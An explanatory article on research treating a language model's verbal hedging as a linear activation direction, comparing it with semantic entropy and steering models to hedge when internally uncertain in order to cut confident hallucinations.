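# Verbal uncertainty as a linear feature in language models, and steering it to match internal uncertainty

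## Expressed doubt, internal uncertainty and directions in activations

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and they tend to state false answers as assertively as true ones. In an example from Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), a model asked for the 29th largest city in England might reply "Bournemouth" or "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". The two replies are either both right or both wrong, but a reader who doesn't know the answer will trust the first more. They differ in verbal uncertainty, the amount of doubt that the wording conveys. Internal uncertainty is how unsure the model is about the answer itself, and a model can have a lot of one kind and little of the other. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues claim that a single direction in a model's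 internal activations controls how much it hedges, and that its verbal uncertainty is only moderately correlated with its internal uncertainty. To judge these claims, a reader needs to know how researchers measure each kind of uncertainty and what it means for a behaviour to have a direction.

Ji and colleagues define verbal uncertainty from the listener's side:

VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

P is the proposition "Bournemouth is the 29th largest city in England". C is the context, here just the question. U is the utterance, the answer exactly as worded, and Pr(P | U, C) is the probability that a listener gives to P after hearing U in that context. If the bare answer "Bournemouth" leaves a listener 90% sure, its verbal uncertainty is 0.1. If "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" leaves the same listener 50% sure, its verbal uncertainty is 0.5. The score does not depend on whether the answer is true, so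 a wrong answer with little or no hedging gets a low score. Researchers call such an answer a confident hallucination. Verbal uncertainty differs from stated confidence, which is the number or category a model gives when asked how sure it is.

People disagree about what hedges mean. In studies surveyed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. So researchers usually have a second language model judge how uncertain an answer sounds from its wording alone. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 for decisiveness, the opposite of verbal uncertainty, and they average the scores over several answers to the same question. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compares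 a similar judge with survey data on how people read phrases such as "highly likely" and finds general agreement.

The scale is rough in the middle, though. In the examples Ji and colleagues put in the judge's instructions, an answer that begins "I'm not really sure about this" scores 0.6 for decisiveness, while one that offers two alternatives without hedging scores 0.5. An answer that declines the question scores 0, so the scale treats abstention, such as "I don't know", as the extreme case of hedging.

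### Measuring internal uncertainty

No instrument reads off how unsure a model is, so every study relies on a proxy. Ji and colleagues use semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced. The researcher first asks the model the same question several times, with enough randomness in the sampling that the answers can differ (Ji and colleagues draw ten). The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. Kuhn and colleagues left this to a small classifier for textual entailment, and when they labelled 300 answers by hand it turned out to be right 92.7% of the time on a set of trivia questions and 95.5% on a second dataset. Finally the researcher takes the share p of the answers that falls in each group and computes the entropy:

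SE = − Σ p ln p

If every answer means the same thing the result is 0, and it is largest when no two answers agree. (Kuhn and colleagues weight the groups by the probability that the model gives to each answer; counting answers is a common approximation.)

An example from the appendix of Ji and colleagues shows how the entropy is calculated. They sampled ten answers to the question "When did McDonald's sell 1 million burgers?" Four declined to give a date, three gave a date in 1954 or 1955, and the other three each had a different meaning, including one that asked which McDonald's the user meant. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which contribute 0.37, 0.36 and three times 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of 1.42. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30, which occurs when all ten have different meanings, as they did for a question about a famous piece in the opera *The Tsar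 Sultan*. Ji and colleagues divide by this maximum to compare the entropy with verbal uncertainty, which runs from 0 to 1, and the McDonald's question gets 0.62.

The entropy depends heavily on how answers are grouped. The dates 1954 and 1955 contradict each other but were put in one group; with 1954 in its own group, the entropy would be 1.61. The procedure can also separate answers that agree. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a question about the launch of a television service that the model answered sometimes with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998". The procedure treated these as different meanings and flagged the model, although its answers were consistent. Yona and colleagues avoid this by checking only whether answers conflict. They define a model's confidence in an answer as the fraction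 of 20 resampled answers that do not contradict it, so "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" count as agreement.

Semantic entropy is also misleading when a model abstains. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model was asked which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding and answered ten times that it did not know. Because all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0, which normally indicates that the model is sure of its answer. Ji and colleagues correctly call this an artefact of the proxy, but it means that comparing verbal uncertainty with semantic entropy will show a large mismatch when the model has behaved well by admitting that it does not know.

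Two other proxies are common. Log-probability confidence starts from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(s | x) = Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

where x is the question and sᵢ the i-th token of the answer s. This costs no extra sampling, but it mixes doubt about wording with doubt about meaning. Kuhn and colleagues imagine a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Over strings the entropy is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Over meanings it is 0.33. Long answers also get lower probabilities than short ones simply because they have more factors, and researchers often divide by the length to compensate.

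The other proxy is a probe trained to predict empirical accuracy, which is how often the language model gets a question right. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts some quantity from a language model's activations.

These proxies can disagree because they measure different things: how far sampled meanings spread, how probable one string of tokens is, and how likely the answer is to be correct. In another of Ji and colleagues' examples, the model was asked for a third divided by a half, read "a third" as 3 and answered 6. All ten samples fell into a single group, so semantic entropy was 0 even though the answer was wrong. A probe trained on accuracy could still give such a question a low score, since the correct answer was part of its training signal, but it depends on the questions it was trained on. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a classifier of this type and found that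 it performed worse on a different dataset.

The comparison uses AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.79, the entropy of token probabilities 0.69 and the trained classifier 0.69. This is decent evidence that semantic entropy is useful for catching errors, but weaker evidence that it captures what the model is unsure about. The test measures how well each proxy predicts whether answers are correct, and there is no known true value of internal uncertainty to compare the proxies with.

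### Calibration and faithful expression

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 45% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.45 should be correct. A model's expression is faithful if the uncertainty it expresses matches its internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is correct.

Yona and colleagues use a thought experiment to distinguish faithfulness from calibration. In it, a model has absorbed a falsehood from conspiracy forums and would repeat it every time. If the model states the falsehood flatly, it expresses its uncertainty faithfully, because it has no internal doubt, but it is badly calibrated. If its developers then train it to hedge according to its odds of being right, it will present the claim as something it is unsure of. Its wording will then match those odds but misrepresent its internal state.

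Which of these should developers want? Users care about whether answers are true, and a faithful expression of misplaced certainty gives them no protection at all. The case for faithfulness is mostly one of feasibility. A model that cannot tell its true answers from its false ones can only be calibrated by hedging everything equally, Yona and colleagues argue, whereas its own uncertainty is in principle always available to it. I.e. faithfulness is a smaller target that a model might actually hit. To measure it they score each response as

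faithfulness = 1 − average over assertions of |decisiveness − confidence|

In their example, a model asked about Barack Obama states flatly that he is an American politician, then gives 1961 as his year of birth but says it is unsure of the date. Suppose the model is fully confident of the first assertion and states it with decisiveness 1, and has confidence 0.9 in the second but states it with decisiveness 0.5. The gaps between confidence and decisiveness are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the response scores 0.8. A simple mean of these scores over many questions would give a high score to any model that is usually confident and always sounds confident, so they give each level of confidence equal weight in the average. By this measure, a model that never hedges gets 0.5, and so does one that hedges at random.

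A perfectly calibrated model can still fail to show a user which answers to doubt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches confidence 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The model in the example has an expected calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

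The difference matters in practice. The same paper simulates a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, a typical value for factual questions. Cutting the error rate to 5% by refusing the least confident answers also refuses 52% of the correct ones. These numbers don't measure how the model words its answers, so *MetaFaith* (2025), a study of how well models put their confidence into words, uses two metrics. It compares internal confidence with accuracy using expected calibration error, and internal confidence with the decisiveness of the wording using a rank correlation.

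### Directions, probes and steering

In a transformer, the type of network that underlies current language models, each token has a vector, typically of thousands of numbers, that is carried from layer to layer in what is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back, so later layers can use it unless something cancels it. Many researchers suspect that models represent some properties of a text, such as its sentiment or its language, as directions in this space. Under this hypothesis, each such property corresponds to a fixed vector and varies with how far the activations lie along it.

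The difference-in-means method finds a candidate direction from two contrasting sets of inputs. For hedging, these are questions the model answers with a lot of hedging and questions it answers flatly. In a made-up example with two coordinates, two questions with hedged answers have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two with flat answers have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and their difference is (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one, r = (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying an activation's coordinates by the matching coordinates of r and adding the results gives how far the activation lies along r. This is 6.4 and 9.2 for the hedged questions, and 3.0 and 2.6 for the flat ones.

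A crude probe follows at once. The two means lie at 7.8 and 2.8, the midpoint is 5.3, and a rule that labels everything above 5.3 as hedged sorts all four questions correctly. In practice researchers fit the weights of a probe by regression, and the result need not point the same way as the difference in means. Now take a new question with activation (2, 3). It lies at 3.6, on the flat side. Steering adds a multiple α of the direction to the activations while the model generates text:

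h ← h + α r

With α = 5, the activation moves from (2, 3) to (5, 7). Its projection onto the verbal uncertainty direction is then 8.6, well within the range for hedged answers. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction.

Steering gives stronger evidence than probing because it tests whether adding r makes the model hedge more. A probe may pick up information in the activations that doesn't affect what the model writes. If adding r changes the wording, the direction has some causal influence on the wording. But r may represent more than hedging. A difference in means includes everything that distinguishes the two sets on average, and questions that get hedged answers are presumably also more obscure than questions that get unhedged ones. Some of r may therefore represent obscurity, and taking the difference in means cannot separate that from hedging. Ji and colleagues take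 their activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written any of the answer, and compute one direction per layer.

### Work before 2025

Attempts to match a model's wording to its reliability go back at least to 2022, when Sabrina Mielke and colleagues published work on what they called linguistic calibration. According to Ulmer and colleagues, Mielke's team trained a separate predictor to estimate how likely a chatbot was to be right, then turned the estimate into control tokens that made the chatbot's reply sound more or less sure. Chatbots were small at the time, and Yona and colleagues note that models of that generation got as few as 5% of trivia questions right. In the same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a model to state calibrated confidence, such as "61%" or "medium confidence", on arithmetic problems.

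Neither approach compared the hedges in an answer with the model's own uncertainty. From 2023 on, semantic entropy provided a way to estimate that uncertainty, and in 2024 Yona and colleagues made the comparison on five Gemini and GPT models, all since superseded. When simply told to answer the question, the models did not hedge at all, even where their resampled answers conflicted. Their faithfulness scores lay between 0.52 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 of a model that never hedges. When the prompt asked for hedges, the best score rose to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure entities, but most combinations of model and prompt stayed below 0.6. Under these prompts, the models often hedged answers with low internal uncertainty and gave uncertain ones without hedges.

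Prompting could make models use words of doubt, but not in the right places, so it was natural to look for a control inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had reported that in each of 13 open chat models, a single difference-in-means direction governs whether the model declines a request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they were distinct, although steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Ji and colleagues, writing before the 2026 paper, used Arditi and Obeso's difference-in-means method, but replaced the harmful and harmless requests with questions that drew hedged answers and questions that drew flat ones.

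## The evidence for a separate direction that controls hedging

Ji and colleagues looked for a direction that controls hedging in three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Mistral-7B from Mistral AI and Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba. The models answered short factual questions from memory. The questions came from three datasets: TriviaQA, written by trivia enthusiasts; NQ-Open, which centres on English Wikipedia; and PopQA, whose questions about named entities come from the Wikidata database. The researchers sampled 10,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions from each dataset.

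### Extracting the direction

Models seldom hedge unprompted, so Ji and colleagues prompted them to give a full answer in at most one sentence and to convey any uncertainty "by precisely hedging this answer". A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored the verbal uncertainty of the answers. The researchers then ranked the questions by average score, keeping only those at 0.05 or less as the certain set and those at 0.9 or more as the uncertain set.

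They then ran the questions through the model and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, at every layer. For layer l, the direction is the difference between the two averages, divided by its own length:

d⁽ˡ⁾ = mean of h⁽ˡ⁾(x) over uncertain questions − mean of h⁽ˡ⁾(x) over certain questions

r⁽ˡ⁾ = d⁽ˡ⁾ / ‖d⁽ˡ⁾‖

Here h⁽ˡ⁾(x) is the activation at layer l for question x, and r⁽ˡ⁾ is the Verbal Uncertainty Feature (VUF) at that layer. These activations come from before the model answers, so they can reflect only its processing of the question, not the hedging words in the answer.

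Keeping only the extremes has the advantage that readers presumably disagree less about "I don't know" and an unhedged "Bournemouth" than about anything in between. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) warns against relying on a single average score per answer because people read hedges so differently.

Its drawback is that the uncertain set probably consists mostly of questions that the model declined to answer. The judge gives a declined answer a verbal uncertainty of 1, while the hedged examples in its instructions score 0.5 or less. If hedged answers score 0.5, a question needs at least eight declined answers out of ten to average 0.9, though the judge may score some heavy hedges higher. The VUF would then be closer to the difference between "I don't know" and "Bournemouth" than to the difference between "maybe Bournemouth" and "Bournemouth".

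Ji and colleagues projected the activations onto the two dimensions in which they vary most. From the middle layers onward, the certain and uncertain questions form two clusters that a straight line can separate. Such separation matters for steering because, across the behaviours covered in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works better when the two sets of activations overlap less along the line between their means. However, Ji and colleagues had already removed every question with a verbal uncertainty score between 0.05 and 0.9, which made the two sets easier to separate. The clusters therefore don't show whether a moderately hedged question lies halfway between them.

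They also compared the directions from the three datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In all three models, the similarity is high from the middle layers onward. Based on both results, they chose layers 15 to 31 for Llama and Mistral and layers 16 to 27 for Qwen.

### Adding and subtracting the direction

To test whether the VUF causes hedging, Ji and colleagues added α times the VUF to the activations of all tokens at each of the chosen layers, then had the judge score the resulting answers. Average verbal uncertainty rose when α was positive and fell when it was negative, and larger magnitudes of α produced larger changes. This held for every combination of model and dataset they tested.

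In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked which river bounds Manhattan Island besides the Hudson and the East. Without steering, it correctly answers the Harlem River. With α at 0.14, it says it is uncertain about the third river and then names the Harlem, and at 0.70 the wording is much the same. At 1.4, it says it cannot verify the name. The direction therefore produces intermediate hedges, even though the model probably declined to answer most of the questions used to find it. This is good evidence that the direction does more than trigger refusals. But steering further along it makes the model abstain, and in this example the user loses a correct answer.

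In a control on Llama, Ji and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently large disturbance would make the model sound less sure. They replaced the VUF with random vectors while steering answers that their detector had flagged as likely to be wrong. The random vectors raised the average verbal uncertainty of wrong answers by no more than 0.02 on any dataset, while the VUF raised it by 0.05 on TriviaQA, 0.12 on PopQA and 0.17 on NQ-Open. The effect on TriviaQA is small, but the direction clearly matters on the other two datasets.

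Adding or subtracting the TriviaQA VUF also changes the verbal uncertainty of answers to NQ-Open and PopQA questions. When Ji and colleagues later used steering to reduce confident errors, this VUF did about as well as their default directions. The direction is therefore unlikely to encode some quirk of trivia questions. However, all three datasets contain short factual questions, so the transfer covers a fairly narrow range.

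Studies report that steering has a similar graded effect on the confidence a model states as a number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this number shifts roughly in proportion to the steering strength. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that steering with difference-in-means directions changes it strongly from the middle layers onward.

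Qwen responded in the same way as the other two models but much more weakly. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation. Qwen's activations are larger, so the means of its hedged and flat questions are further apart, and a vector of length one covers a smaller share of the distance. If the means are 5 apart, an α of 5 moves an activation the whole way from one to the other. If every activation is ten times larger, the means are 50 apart and the same α moves an activation a tenth of the way.

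This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that Ji and colleagues divided the vector by its length. An earlier version of the paper reported the same weak response in Qwen but gave the formula without that division. Without it, the vector would have grown with the distance between the clusters, and the size of Qwen's activations would not explain the weak response. The detection results are identical in the two versions, so Ji and colleagues most likely normalised all along and left the step out of the formula at first. The later version still leaves the differences in sensitivity between models to future work. Measuring α as a fraction of the distance between the two means would show whether the size of Qwen's activations explains its weak response.

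### One vector per layer

Here, "a single direction" means one direction per layer. Ji and colleagues steer with 17 vectors in Llama and Mistral and 12 in Qwen, one for each chosen layer. They claim that within each layer, one direction in a space of several thousand dimensions is enough to shift how much the model hedges.

The shifts also accumulate, because the residual stream carries each one forward to later layers. If the vectors at layers 15 to 31 were identical, an α of 1 would shift the activation at the last layer by 17 times that vector, not counting how the steering changes the layers' own outputs. The values of α in these experiments therefore can't be compared with those in a study that steers at one layer.

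The method could not have found more than one direction, because a difference in means yields exactly one vector per layer, however many mechanisms the model has for hedging. The steering results show that moving along this vector is sufficient to change verbal uncertainty, but not that hedging depends on it alone. Later work on features and circuits has taken up that question.

### Is the judge finding what it put there?

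A language model judge selects the questions used to extract the direction and scores the answers after steering. If the judge consistently counted some other property of the text as uncertainty, such as an apologetic tone, the extraction would pick out that property. Steering would then increase it and raise the judge's verbal uncertainty scores, so the experiment would appear to succeed even if a human reader noticed no more doubt than before.

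Ji and colleagues raise this possibility and address it by extracting the direction without a judge. They wrote one list of expressions of personal doubt, such as "I simply don't know", and another of expressions that nobody knows, such as "this is still an open question". They then used a model that turns sentences into vectors to measure how close each answer was to the expressions on each list. For Llama, sorting the questions by either measure gave directions very similar to those found with the judge, from the middle layers on. Replacing the judge with Mixtral-8x7B or Qwen2.5-72B also gave similar directions.

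They then steered Llama on TriviaQA with the direction from the list of personal doubts, and the judge's scores rose and fell with α as before. This is the most important part of the reply because selection and scoring now use different methods, so a quirk of the judge is unlikely to explain the result.

The reply is incomplete because many expressions on the lists are plain abstentions ("No idea, sorry", "Not a clue"), so a direction that mainly represents declining would also pass this test. A language model still scores the steered answers, and the test covers only one model and one dataset. Having people rate the steered answers would help most. The conference version by Ji and colleagues includes a human evaluation of the judge's scores, which helps show whether the judge can recognize hedges in general.

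### How far hedging and internal uncertainty come apart

The evidence so far concerns control over hedging. The claim that hedging is separate from internal uncertainty rests mainly on the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. The table gives this correlation before steering, with the share of questions the model declined in brackets. The figures come from Ji and colleagues, who also tested the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

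| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 (5.4%) | 0.38 (9.1%) | 0.05 (42.8%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.46 (1.9%) | 0.24 (6.1%) | 0.15 (15.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 (3.5%) | 0.31 (8.0%) | 0.08 (37.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.71 (0.9%) | 0.49 (3.5%) | 0.59 (14.0%) |

Abstention could account for much of the apparently complete separation for Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA (0.05). If the model declines a question in every sample, that question has high verbal uncertainty but a semantic entropy of 0.

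A made-up example with ten questions shows how much refusals can lower the correlation between verbal uncertainty and entropy. On four questions the model answers consistently and without hedging, so both measures are 0. On three it hedges and its answers vary, so both are 1. The correlation over these seven questions is 1. On the last three the model always declines to answer, which gives a verbal uncertainty of 1 and an entropy of 0. Including them lowers the correlation to 0.53.

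The made-up share of 30% is close to the 31.0% of PopQA questions on which Ji and colleagues report consistent abstention. The share is 3.2% on NQ-Open and 1.4% on TriviaQA. In the same kind of calculation, a share of 3.2% would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.94, so consistent abstention can't explain the correlation of 0.38 for Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Open. This makes the 0.38 better evidence of separateness than the more striking 0.05.

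Measurement noise also lowers the correlation between hedging and semantic entropy. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, a model named Auroras Encore in all four of the sampled answers that Ji and colleagues print. The answers disagreed about the jockey and the winning time, and the semantic entropy was 1.83, about 80% of the maximum for ten answers, even though the model was sure of the horse. If the model then names the horse without hedging, that counts as a mismatch, but only because semantic entropy is an imperfect proxy for internal uncertainty. Random error in either measure weakens a correlation even when the two underlying quantities are identical, so the correlation of 0.38 is a lower limit on how closely hedging follows internal uncertainty.

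The stronger evidence is that many of the mismatches occur on questions the model gets wrong. For Llama on TriviaQA, Ji and colleagues took the model's most likely answer to each question and sorted the questions into correct, wrong, partly declined and consistently declined. Many of the wrong answers combine high semantic entropy with low verbal uncertainty. The model gives different answers to these questions on different attempts and expresses little doubt about each, even though the prompt for measuring verbal uncertainty asked for hedges. Noise from extra details may explain some of these cases, but it is unlikely to explain a large group concentrated among the errors.

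The evidence suggests that the smaller models often fail to put their uncertainty into words, but it does not show that verbal and internal uncertainty have separate mechanisms. Hedging could depend on the same internal signal and reflect it poorly. The correlations average 0.60 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.34 for the 8B model, which suggests that the gap between internal and verbal uncertainty may narrow as models grow, though one pair of models is weak evidence for a trend.

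### Detecting wrong answers from both signals

If verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy carry different information, the two together should predict hallucinations better than either alone. Ji and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, using both values for a question to estimate the probability that the answer is a hallucination. They scored the predictions by AUROC.

| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy | Verbal uncertainty | Both |
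|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| | PopQA | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 |
| | PopQA | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 |
| | PopQA | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

Combining verbal uncertainty with semantic entropy beats semantic entropy alone in all nine rows, by 0.055 on average. But semantic entropy is the weaker of the two signals in five of those rows. The average gain over the better single signal in each row is 0.018, and for Qwen on PopQA, verbal uncertainty alone scores slightly higher than the combination. For Llama, the gain is 0.005 on TriviaQA and 0.045 on PopQA. With about 1,000 test questions, the standard error of one score is around 0.02. Comparing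 two scores on the same questions removes part of that error, but a gain of 0.005 is still too small to count as evidence.

The gains are larger on PopQA because Llama declined far more questions there. Ji and colleagues count a declined question as free of hallucination, so any signal that predicts whether the model will decline also helps to predict errors. Llama declined 42.8% of the PopQA questions, answered 33.7% wrongly, and answered 23.5% correctly. At these rates, a rule that only checks whether the answer is a refusal would reach an AUROC of 0.82, above the combined detector's 0.757. On TriviaQA, where Llama declined 5.4% of the questions, the same rule would reach 0.54.

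An appendix result supports this. A probe that predicts whether Llama's verbal uncertainty will be high scores 0.68 as an error detector on TriviaQA and 0.36 on PopQA. A score below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, so PopQA questions with higher predicted verbal uncertainty tended to produce fewer errors. On that dataset, high uncertainty mostly means that the model is about to decline to answer. Logistic regression can use the signal whether it rises or falls with errors, but a detector fitted on one dataset would probably give misleading results on the other.

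A check for refusals can only run after the model has answered, whereas the method of Ji and colleagues could flag a risky question before the model writes anything. They trained probes to predict both verbal and semantic uncertainty from the last token of the question. For Llama, combining the two predictions gives an AUROC of 0.735 on TriviaQA, 0.572 on NQ-Open and 0.748 on PopQA, compared with 0.669, 0.541 and 0.702 for a probe that predicts semantic entropy alone. They describe the results as similar to those of the version that samples answers. Accuracy is similar, but AUROC is 0.06 lower on TriviaQA and 0.09 lower on NQ-Open, where it is only slightly better than guessing.

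Hedging is an even weaker signal of whether an answer is right when the prompt doesn't invite doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured unprompted hedging and found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56.

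## Steering a model to hedge when it is uncertain

Besides detecting likely errors, Ji and colleagues changed how the model words its answers, using a method they call Mechanistic Uncertainty Calibration (MUC). While the model answers, MUC adds the VUF to its activations, in an amount that depends on how far the model's internal uncertainty exceeds the uncertainty it expresses. The method needs no further training. Ideally, only the hedging changes and the answer stays the same.

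### How the method sets the steering strength

For each question, MUC needs SU, the semantic entropy divided by its maximum, and VU, the verbal uncertainty. The logistic regression that detects errors combines the two. If it doesn't flag the answer, the model answers as usual. If it does, Ji and colleagues steer all tokens of the answer at each of the chosen layers:

h ← h + α r

α = clip(SU − VU, 0, max)

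Here r is the VUF at that layer. The clip function sets negative gaps between SU and VU to 0 and caps positive ones at max. The layers are the same as in the earlier steering tests, and the VUFs combine those from the three datasets. Ji and colleagues also steer Llama-3.1-70B but list no layers for it.

Suppose, for example, that a model's ten answers to a question fall into seven groups, with three answers in one group, two in another and five on their own. The semantic entropy is 1.83, so SU is 0.80. If the model words these answers assertively, with a VU of 0.10, then α is 0.70. In the example about Manhattan's rivers, an α of 0.70 led the model to say that it was not certain but still name the Harlem River.

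On another question, all ten answers agree and are worded confidently, so SU is 0 and VU is, say, 0.05. The gap is −0.05, which the clip function raises to 0, so the answer doesn't change. If all ten answers agree but the model says each time that it isn't really sure, VU might be 0.40. The gap is then −0.40 and α is again 0. The formula can only add hedging, so the reader still gets a hedge that the model's consistency doesn't justify.

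Ji and colleagues don't let α go below zero, although subtracting the VUF would make a model more assertive. They don't explain this limit, but it is sensible because without it, steering could push a model from honestly admitting ignorance towards an unhedged guess. For example, a model that replies "I don't know" ten times has an SU of 0 and a VU of 1, so α would be −1. The limit also leaves many mismatches uncorrected. On PopQA, where Llama-3.1-8B often declines in every sample, SU and VU fall on opposite sides of their thresholds for 50.7% of questions before steering and 44.7% afterwards.

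The upper limit is harder to explain, because SU and VU both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 and a limit of 1 or more should have no effect. But Ji and colleagues set it to 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.4 for Mistral, 3.0 for Qwen and 4.0 for Llama-3.1-70B, and limits of 1, 3 and 5 gave different results on Qwen. Most likely, their code multiplies the gap by this number, which would make it a strength setting for each model. If so, implementing the printed formula would steer Qwen at a third of the intended strength and Llama-3.1-70B at a quarter.

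### Results on four models

Ji and colleagues classify every response as correct, wrong or a refusal. A wrong answer counts as a confident hallucination if its verbal uncertainty is below a threshold. They count every wrong answer given before steering as confident because, they say, the models rarely hedge without refusing. The table gives percentages of all questions, averaged over TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA, before and after MUC.

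| Model | Confident hallucinations | All wrong answers | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

MUC reduces confident hallucinations in all four models, by 21% to 38% of their original rate. The mean matches the average relative reduction of 29.6% that Ji and colleagues report. Much of this reduction comes from models refusing to answer. Before steering, Llama-3.1-8B answered 32.4 of every 100 questions wrongly without hedging. With MUC, it answers 22.3 wrongly without a hedge and 3.4 wrongly with one, and the other 6.7 are no longer wrong answers. Steering doesn't give the model new knowledge,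 so nearly all of those 6.7, which make up two thirds of the reduction, must have become refusals. The share is also about two thirds for Mistral, but 44% for Llama-3.1-70B and 37% for Qwen. Counting all wrong answers, hedged or not, the average relative reduction is about 16%.

The mix of refusals and hedged wrong answers varies a lot between datasets. Confident hallucinations fall most for Mistral on PopQA, from 58.2% to 26.7%, but its refusals rise from 15.4% to 43.6%. Qwen on TriviaQA comes closest to MUC's goal. Its confident hallucinations fall from 37.9% to 23.4%, its refusals rise only from 3.5% to 7.5%, and after steering it gives hedged wrong answers to 11.0% of the questions.

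A refusal is still better for the user than a confident error, but it weakens the contrast that Ji and colleagues draw with earlier work on abstention. In that work, models decline when they are unsure, whereas MUC is meant to put graded doubt into the text. Ji and colleagues also don't compare MUC with the simpler baseline of replacing each answer the detector flags with "I don't know", without steering. For the two smaller models where refusals dominate, it is unclear how much MUC would gain over that baseline.

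Most of the new refusals are on questions the model would have got wrong. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rises by 8.8 percentage points and its rate of correct answers falls by 2.1 points, so about a quarter of the extra refusals replaced a correct answer. If the extra refusals had been chosen at random from the questions it used to answer, that share would have been 60%. For Mistral, the share is 14%, compared with 49% for random refusals.

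Stronger steering reduces confident hallucinations further, at least where Ji and colleagues tested it. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the confident hallucination rate falls from 37.9% without steering to 27.3%, 23.4% and 18.6% at limits of 1, 3 and 5. At the strongest setting, correct answers fall only from 58.6% to 57.9%, and 14.3 of the 19.3 points cut from confident hallucinations are wrong answers that now include a hedge. This is the best result in the paper, and a developer might well prefer a limit of 5 to the limit of 3 that Ji and colleagues use in their main experiments. But it comes from one model on one dataset, and Qwen is the model that responds least to a given α. Even at a limit of 5, more than half of Qwen's remaining wrong answers still count as confident.

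### Measures of agreement

Ji and colleagues also report that MUC brings verbal and semantic uncertainty closer together. The correlation between them rises from 0.34 to 0.55 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.28 to 0.60 in Mistral, from 0.32 to 0.39 in Qwen and from 0.60 to 0.76 in Llama-3.1-70B. The share of questions on which the two disagree falls by an average of 28.4% in relative terms.

These figures show little more than that the steering works as designed. MUC adds verbal uncertainty in proportion to semantic entropy, so the two will almost automatically correlate better. The agreement improves even when semantic entropy is a poor measure of what a model is unsure about, as it is when answers differ only in side details. The fall in confident hallucinations is better evidence because it is measured against reference answers, which are not used to set α.

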